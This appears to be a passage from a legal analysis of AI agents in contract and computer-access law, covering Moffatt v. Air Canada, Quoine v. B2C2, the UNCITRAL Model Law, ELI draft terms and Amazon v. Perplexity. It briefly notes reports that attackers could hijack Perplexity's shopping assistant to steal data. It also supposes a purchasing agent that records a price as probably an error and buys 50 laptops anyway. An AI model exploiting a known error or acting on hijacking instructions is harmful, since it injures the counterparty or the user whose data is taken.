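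Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it to identify harms for engineers to prevent, partly through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A hotel's or bank's API can refuse a request outright, whereas a human assistant can only be told not to make it. They also want developers to train systems to follow fiduciary duties of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that the field has neglected the third parties who deal with an agent.

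Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. For example, an employer can't discipline software by withholding a bonus, as it could with a human assistant.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week and did not receive it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

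In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

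Rivers did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. He held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. With the bereavement discount, the two flights would have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars. Rivers put the amount paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two tickets, as he itemized them, add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an arithmetic slip.)

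The decision is good authority that a company cannot blame its chatbot, but it leaves many questions open. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline.

Customers could also find negligence harder to prove in future. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested a generative chatbot thoroughly, monitored it and corrected errors quickly could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even though one customer got a wrong answer. The company would still be responsible for making the statement, but might not be liable in negligence. A customer who accepted a price the chatbot quoted could avoid that argument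 by suing for breach of contract, where the company's care is normally irrelevant.

Some businesses simply accept the cost of their software's mistakes. Desai and Riedl cite an April 2026 New York Times report on an entrepreneur who ran a company's sales and customer service with AI tools. When the software misquoted prices, he honored them and kept testing it for further errors.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

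In *Quoine*, programs acted on both sides of the disputed deals. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software made almost all the standing offers there. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to that software, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped making offers. By April 19 few offers remained. The exchange's system calculated from those offers that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

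The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran unattended. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the software found too few offers to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although filled orders were "irreversible" under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

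Quoine's main defense was one-sided mistake. Contract law generally holds people to what they appeared to agree, but in Singapore a contract is void at common law if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a judge may set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

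At common law, a party cannot escape a contract merely because they were mistaken about a fact that is not one of its terms. Under *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer who buys new oats believing they are old must keep them unless the seller knows he thinks the contract itself promises old oats.

### The programmer's knowledge

The majority, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. It found that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had not been mistaken about any term of the contract, because the programs had arrived at the price as designed.

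The judges also asked whether B2C2 would have had the necessary knowledge if this mistake had counted. Nobody at the firm knew the trades were happening. But its program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace what it did to Boonen, who wrote it. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They also counted anything he learned before the trades took place, because otherwise a trader could discover a fault, leave the program running and claim he had written it innocently.

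The evidence favored Boonen. He had cut the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the customers' mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" that began with Quoine's own oversight.

Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He agreed that the case did not fit the common-law rule, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity. He thought the majority's approach could hardly ever help the mistaken party, because the programmer would have to have foreseen the error or believed that every possible trade at that price must be a mistake. Lord Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would instead have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances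 would have thought. B2C2 itself recognised that something had gone wrong. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades. Both sides had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it became final, and the court should not add a "last look" they had not agreed to. Quoine had tried to reserve that right in a notice on its website about "aberrant" prices, but the notice was never part of its contract with users.

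On the facts argued in court, Lord Mance's result is fairer. B2C2 recognized the error as soon as a person looked, and enforcing the trades gave it an unearned windfall. The need for certainty is a strong argument for enforcing trades in a fast market, and B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But nobody argued that those sales were a reason to refuse cancellation.

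### When nobody chose the price

The majority's method depends on a person having written the rule the program followed. The trial judge had warned that the law would need to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley thinks *Quoine* might have been much harder to resolve if B2C2's software had set its own price limits.

Suppose a store's AI agent lists a $1,900 laptop for $19 one night. Another company's AI purchasing agent, instructed to keep the office well equipped at the best price, orders 50 and records in its log that the price is probably an error. If a human buyer had written that note, the contract would be void in Singapore, because the buyer would have actual knowledge of a mistake about the price, which the courts there treat as a fundamental term. But the buyer's staff are asleep, and the programmers who built the underlying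 model have never heard of either company. Under the majority's test, nobody knew of the mistake, so the buyer might keep the laptops.

A court could avoid this by treating the log as evidence of the buyer's own knowledge. The law normally attributes what a human agent knows to the principal, but the tool theory has no such rule for software. Lord Mance's test suits the case better because it needs only the price and the circumstances, so it also applies where the system keeps no readable log. It would make some bargains less certain, so a court should confine it, as he did, to fundamental errors where the deal can be undone without harming third parties.

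A vague instruction causes a different problem. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with "some beach time" and "cool experiences". The doctrine of mistake compares what a person intended with what she agreed to. If the agent books something expensive and dull, the user will struggle to show that she was mistaken about any term, because she had almost no terms in mind. The better answer is that the booking binds her, since the hotel could not have known what she would like.

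### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. A new Commonwealth model law aims to help member states adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

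Under Article 7, the parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under the official guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The rule therefore favors attributing an agent's actions to the company that set it to work rather than to the developer that rents out the model. It covers only contracts, and does not address who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it, a question the Ninth Circuit has considered in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

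Attribution under Article 7 does not determine liability, and a user can still sue the provider under other law. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. It left the question to judges because legal systems vary too much.

Article 8, which states may leave out, addresses mistaken deals. A party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. In the laptop example, the store could not reasonably have expected a price of $19, and any buyer should have known that, so the buyer loses the laptops, and no one has to examine what a programmer was thinking. The hotel in Bora Bora keeps its booking because it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

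Article 8 leaves two uncertainties. First, generative AI is widely known to make errors, so the buyer could argue that the store should have expected one. The guide answers this fairly well by focusing on the particular action, since expecting some errors is different from expecting a 99% discount. Second, the article does not specify when the other party must have known. Quoine would probably win if B2C2's knowledge the next morning counted, but if only knowledge at the time of trading counted, the disagreement between Lord Mance and the majority would arise again.

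### Draft terms for unexpected deals

Companies can address this question in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, which adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025, is now working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can use. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the latest working draft, dated May 28, 2026. The institute has not yet approved it.

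Under the draft, each party normally bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can then define an "unexpected outcome" as an action outside the limits in their contract, one that departs from the user's own settings, or one that they could not reasonably have expected. There are four options for dealing with it:

- **Option A:** The action does not bind the party whose system took it.
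- **Option B:** That party can object promptly, and the two sides review the action together.
- **Option C:** The action does not bind that party, which must give prompt notice, but it may choose to accept the deal anyway.
- **Option D:** The action does not bind that party if it gives prompt notice. Otherwise the deal stands.

Option B gives little protection, because the deal stands unless the other side agrees to release the objector. Under Option C, a company could keep the errors that turned out well and reject the rest, limited only by the duty to give prompt notice. Unlike Article 8, Options A, C and D do not require that the other side knew or should have known of the error. A supplier that accepted an ordinary-looking order in good faith and had started making the goods could therefore lose the sale because the buyer's agent had exceeded a limit the supplier could not see. Combining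 Option D's deadline with Article 8's knowledge test would be fairer to such a supplier and would still let the store cancel the $19 laptops.

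## AI agents on other companies' websites: Amazon v. Perplexity

When a customer sends an AI agent to buy something online, the purchase usually binds the customer, but the store may not want the agent on its website. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon tried to keep out a shopping assistant that its customers had chosen, relying on 1980s laws meant to punish hackers.

Perplexity, an AI company, launched Comet, a web browser, in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, and made it free that October. Comet works much like Google Chrome but has an optional assistant that carries out tasks in the browser. A user who has logged in to Amazon can ask the assistant to find and order a kettle.

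In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), gave the company's version of how the dispute began. In late 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon complained, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until they had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet's assistant in the store and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025.

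Much of the argument was about Comet's user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so the assistant looked like a person shopping.

### What travels between the three computers

The result on appeal depended on how Perplexity's assistant works, which the law firm WSGR describes based on the court's opinion. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The assistant then carries out the instructions in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers.

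Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the clearest description of how the agent works came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organizations, and that the judges found it consistent with both companies' accounts. By that description, Perplexity's servers direct the shopping, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from the customer's own machine.

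### The hacking statute and two precedents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a federal criminal law from 1986 that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorization, or exceeded the authorization it had;
- thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce;
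- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because that requires entering parts of a computer that are off limits, regardless of motive. It also defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or folder.

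The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* was more helpful to Amazon. Power ran a website that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place, and users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, so Power switched to others. The court held that once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its permission, the users' permission was no longer enough. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out even though the friend has let him use the box. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the statute, so Facebook's demand that Power stop was important.

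Judge Maxine Chesney of the Northern District of California applied *Power Ventures* to Comet on March 9, 2026. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", which had told Perplexity to stop. Amazon met the $5,000 threshold by showing how many hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Although she thought the case was close, Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond.

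The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal.

### The arguments on appeal

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity did much more than supply software. Perplexity's servers chose the assistant's steps inside customers' private accounts, and the company itself had described the assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. A shop can ban a personal shopper even if a customer sent him, and *Power Ventures* gave websites a similar right. Amazon also argued that it could not protect customers from an agent it could not recognize. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data.

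Amazon demanded that Comet identify itself, and presented this as a modest request for transparency. The agent terms in Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) let the company limit any agent "at our sole discretion", so if Comet had complied, Amazon could have shut it out the next day.

Perplexity argued in its opening brief that its assistant acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari, which fills in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so it has an obvious interest in shoppers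 seeing its pages, but a company can enforce a legal right for selfish reasons. Perplexity's stronger argument was that a customer may use whatever software she likes to reach her own account.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union argued in a joint brief that journalists and researchers also use automated tools to study online platforms, often through accounts that volunteers let them use. On Amazon's reading of the law, a platform could stop such an investigation by sending a letter. The $5,000 threshold would be little protection, because a platform could reach it by paying staff to block the tool. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to *Power Ventures*, which the three appeal judges could not overrule.

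Website owners had allies too. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

### Who "accesses" the website

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. On August 4, 2026, the panel lifted the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

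The judges started from *Van Buren*, which defines access as entering a computer. They first found that Perplexity itself did not enter Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicate with Amazon's.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies, so the judges concluded that only a person can access a computer under the statute. The assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the judges held that those activities alone are not access.

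Neither side's precedents fitted well. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the analysis in *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization, whereas the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* were deciding who had gained access. Perplexity could point to *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge found that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's servers because it collected only data that Meta had already sent to users. But the judges in Perplexity's case noted that Comet's assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

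The weakest part of the judges' reasoning is the step from calling the assistant a tool to concluding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site. Because "whoever" includes companies, the definition rules out the assistant but not Perplexity. Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity was using it when it placed the order. The judges' answer is sensible when the user asks the assistant to buy a kettle, since she has her own account and could have clicked the same buttons herself. It would be less convincing if the assistant had opened pages for Perplexity's benefit that she had no interest in.

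Calling an AI agent a tool also does not make a customer's data private. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge called ChatGPT a tool when he rejected the idea that a litigant had disclosed her drafts by using it. But the Ninth Circuit accepted that Perplexity may receive pictures of a customer's browser, and still held that the customer was the one gaining access.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. They thought Amazon's reading would stretch an anti-hacking law far beyond its purpose and could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's website.

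If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, could Amazon now bring claims against her? Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, raises this question. A hacking claim against a typical customer would probably fail because she has a valid password and enters only her own account. Under *Van Buren*, she has not gone anywhere off limits, and under *Power Ventures*, breaking the terms of use is not enough on its own. Her position would be worse if Amazon closed her account and she used the assistant to get back in.

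### The California claim and the remaining factors

California's computer-crime statute defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer, and it prohibits accessing someone's computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. The judges acknowledged the broader definition but held that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access. They decided that it was again the user, so the two claims would "rise and fall together".

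The California part of the opinion is harder to accept than the federal part. An instruction from Perplexity's server leads directly to a click on Amazon's site, which arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. Both the user and Perplexity could be causes, as a passenger and a driver can both cause a trip. The judges could have relied more on lenity here, since the California statute also carries criminal penalties.

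Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and the judges found its evidence weak. They thought customers who disliked shopping through the assistant would blame the assistant, which they had chosen, rather than Amazon. They also found little proof of a cybersecurity threat. An injunction would also "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

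The ruling is limited. The judges wrote, "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and decided only what access means under the statutes before them, for this assistant and on this evidence. They did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Rijo's summary, that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic, is therefore too broad. The decision also concerned only a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can return to Judge Chesney with better evidence of how Comet works.

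On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had used the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). Appeal judges normally defer to a trial judge's decision on an injunction. But they owe much less deference to a trial judge's reading of a statute, and the panel ruled mainly on a question of that kind.

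On September 10 the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon would normally have until December 9, 90 days after the refusal, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### An agent on the company's own servers

Some AI agents run a browser on their provider's computers and log in with the customer's password. The provider's machine then contacts Amazon directly, which is close to what Power did with Facebook. WSGR advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit.

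A customer who asks an agent to buy a kettle might not notice whether the browser runs on her laptop or in a data center. It is odd for a hacking law to depend on that difference, and a future court might decide that the user is still the one gaining access when she rents a browser in the cloud. But *Power Ventures* binds judges in the Ninth Circuit, so a company whose cloud agent kept accessing a site after a cease-and-desist letter would need another way to distinguish the case.

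"Buy with Pro" would have been even harder to defend. The accounts belonged to Perplexity, so it could hardly argue that its customers were using their own access.

Copyright courts have faced a similar question about who acts when a system runs automatically. In *Netcom* (1995), a court held that an internet provider had not itself copied a work when its servers automatically reproduced a user's post. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which gave each subscriber a tiny antenna for watching television online, was itself performing the programs even though subscribers chose what to watch. The law blog internetcases concludes from these decisions that a company may count as the actor if it built its system specifically to produce the result that creates liability, and it places Comet closer to *Netcom*. That is reasonable for a general-purpose browser, but a product built only to shop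 on Amazon after Amazon had banned it would look more like Aereo.

### An agent with less direction

The judges noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Suppose instead that a customer tells an agent to keep her kitchen stocked. Six weeks later it logs in overnight, compares 40 products and buys coffee. She gave an instruction but did not choose the day, the website or the coffee.

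Under the UNCITRAL approach to automated contracts, the order would still be the user's. A judge could similarly hold that she accesses the site whenever her agent does, because she set it to work. But the hacking statute requires intentional access, and she may not even know that the agent used Amazon. If she did not intend to enter the site and the agent cannot intend anything, either the provider intended it or nobody did. Without anyone's intent, the website's owner would have no claim under this statute, even if it had objected to the access. To avoid that result, a court might look more closely at what the provider designed the agent to do.

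### Terms written against "robots"

In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects that disputes over AI agents will come to center mainly on contracts.

Amazon's conditions grant each customer a license for "personal and non-commercial use" of the site. The license excludes "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Many websites have a similar exclusion, usually to stop competitors from copying their catalogs.

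The word "robot" appears in the clause between "data mining" and "similar data gathering and extraction tools", which suggests that it means programs that collect data in bulk. An assistant is a robot only in the looser sense that it operates a website automatically. The judge in the *RosettaBooks* case also interpreted "book form" by looking at the words around it. A customer who uses an assistant to buy one kettle is also making the personal use that the license allows. If doubt remained, a court would probably read the clause against Amazon, which wrote it.

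The same paragraph gives Amazon two better arguments. The license also excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", and an assistant that compares kettles collects prices. But read literally, this would forbid shoppers from writing prices on a notepad, so a court would look for a narrower meaning. The license further excludes copying account information "for the benefit of any third party". Screenshots of a customer's account go to Perplexity, but mainly for the customer's benefit. If Perplexity also trained its models on them, Amazon's argument would be much stronger.

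By May 30, 2025, about six weeks before Comet's launch, Amazon's conditions had a separate section on agents, so Amazon does not have to rely on the old clause. The section defines an agent as software or a service that acts on someone's behalf in an "autonomous or semi-autonomous" way. An agent must identify itself in its user-agent string, must not imitate human typing or get around blocks, and must stay away if Amazon asks. These terms plainly cover Comet's assistant. They may also cover ordinary software, since a browser that fills in an address by itself takes at least semi-autonomous action.

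Amazon's new section on agents carries the usual risk of rewriting a contract, which is that the change can be read as a sign that the old wording was not enough. If other retailers still have only a "robots" clause, their customers' lawyers will point out that Amazon thought agents needed separate treatment.

The duty in the agent terms falls on anyone who uses an agent on the site, but the customer cannot change what Comet writes in its user-agent string. Only Perplexity can, and it may not be a party to the contract. Amazon's conditions bind people who use its services, and the Ninth Circuit considers the user to be the one who enters the site. Amazon might answer that Perplexity accepted the conditions when it ran its own accounts for "Buy with Pro" in 2024, but Amazon would have to show that the current terms still bind Perplexity.

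### What Amazon could recover

Amazon would win very little by suing a customer. Contract damages compensate for loss, and a customer who pays the listed price for a kettle has cost Amazon at most the value of some advertisements she did not see. It would be simpler to close her account and cancel her orders, which the conditions let Amazon do at its discretion. But Amazon would lose a paying customer whether it sued her or closed her account.

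Suing a customer would also be awkward. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that new conditions took effect on August 14, ten days after the ruling. The new conditions keep the section on agents and send most disputes with customers to individual arbitration, after 60 days of negotiation. An arbitrator's decision about one shopper's assistant would not bind anyone else, so Amazon could not use it to establish what its agent terms mean.

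Perplexity is the more promising target. If the agent terms bind customers, Amazon could accuse Perplexity of tortious interference, meaning that it knowingly caused customers to break their contracts. Amazon's letters would prove that Perplexity knew about the terms, and Comet's design makes it impossible for customers to comply. Amazon could claim the money it spent detecting and blocking the assistant, which Judge Chesney found was well over $5,000. It would struggle to prove how much advertising revenue it had lost.

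WSGR lists two other possible claims. The first is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, including computers. California requires actual harm to the system, under a 2003 decision about an ex-employee's emails to Intel's staff. An assistant that loads pages at a shopper's pace causes almost none. The second claim is under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Amazon could cite the workaround Perplexity released within 24 hours of Amazon's block, but it would have to explain how blocking one browser protects pages that the same customer can open in another.

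Goldman points out that Ticketmaster won on several theories in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats, though he reads the facts as showing that the brokers ran the software themselves. An injunction on one of those theories would help Amazon far more than damages, but to get one before trial, Amazon would need much better evidence of harm than the Ninth Circuit saw.
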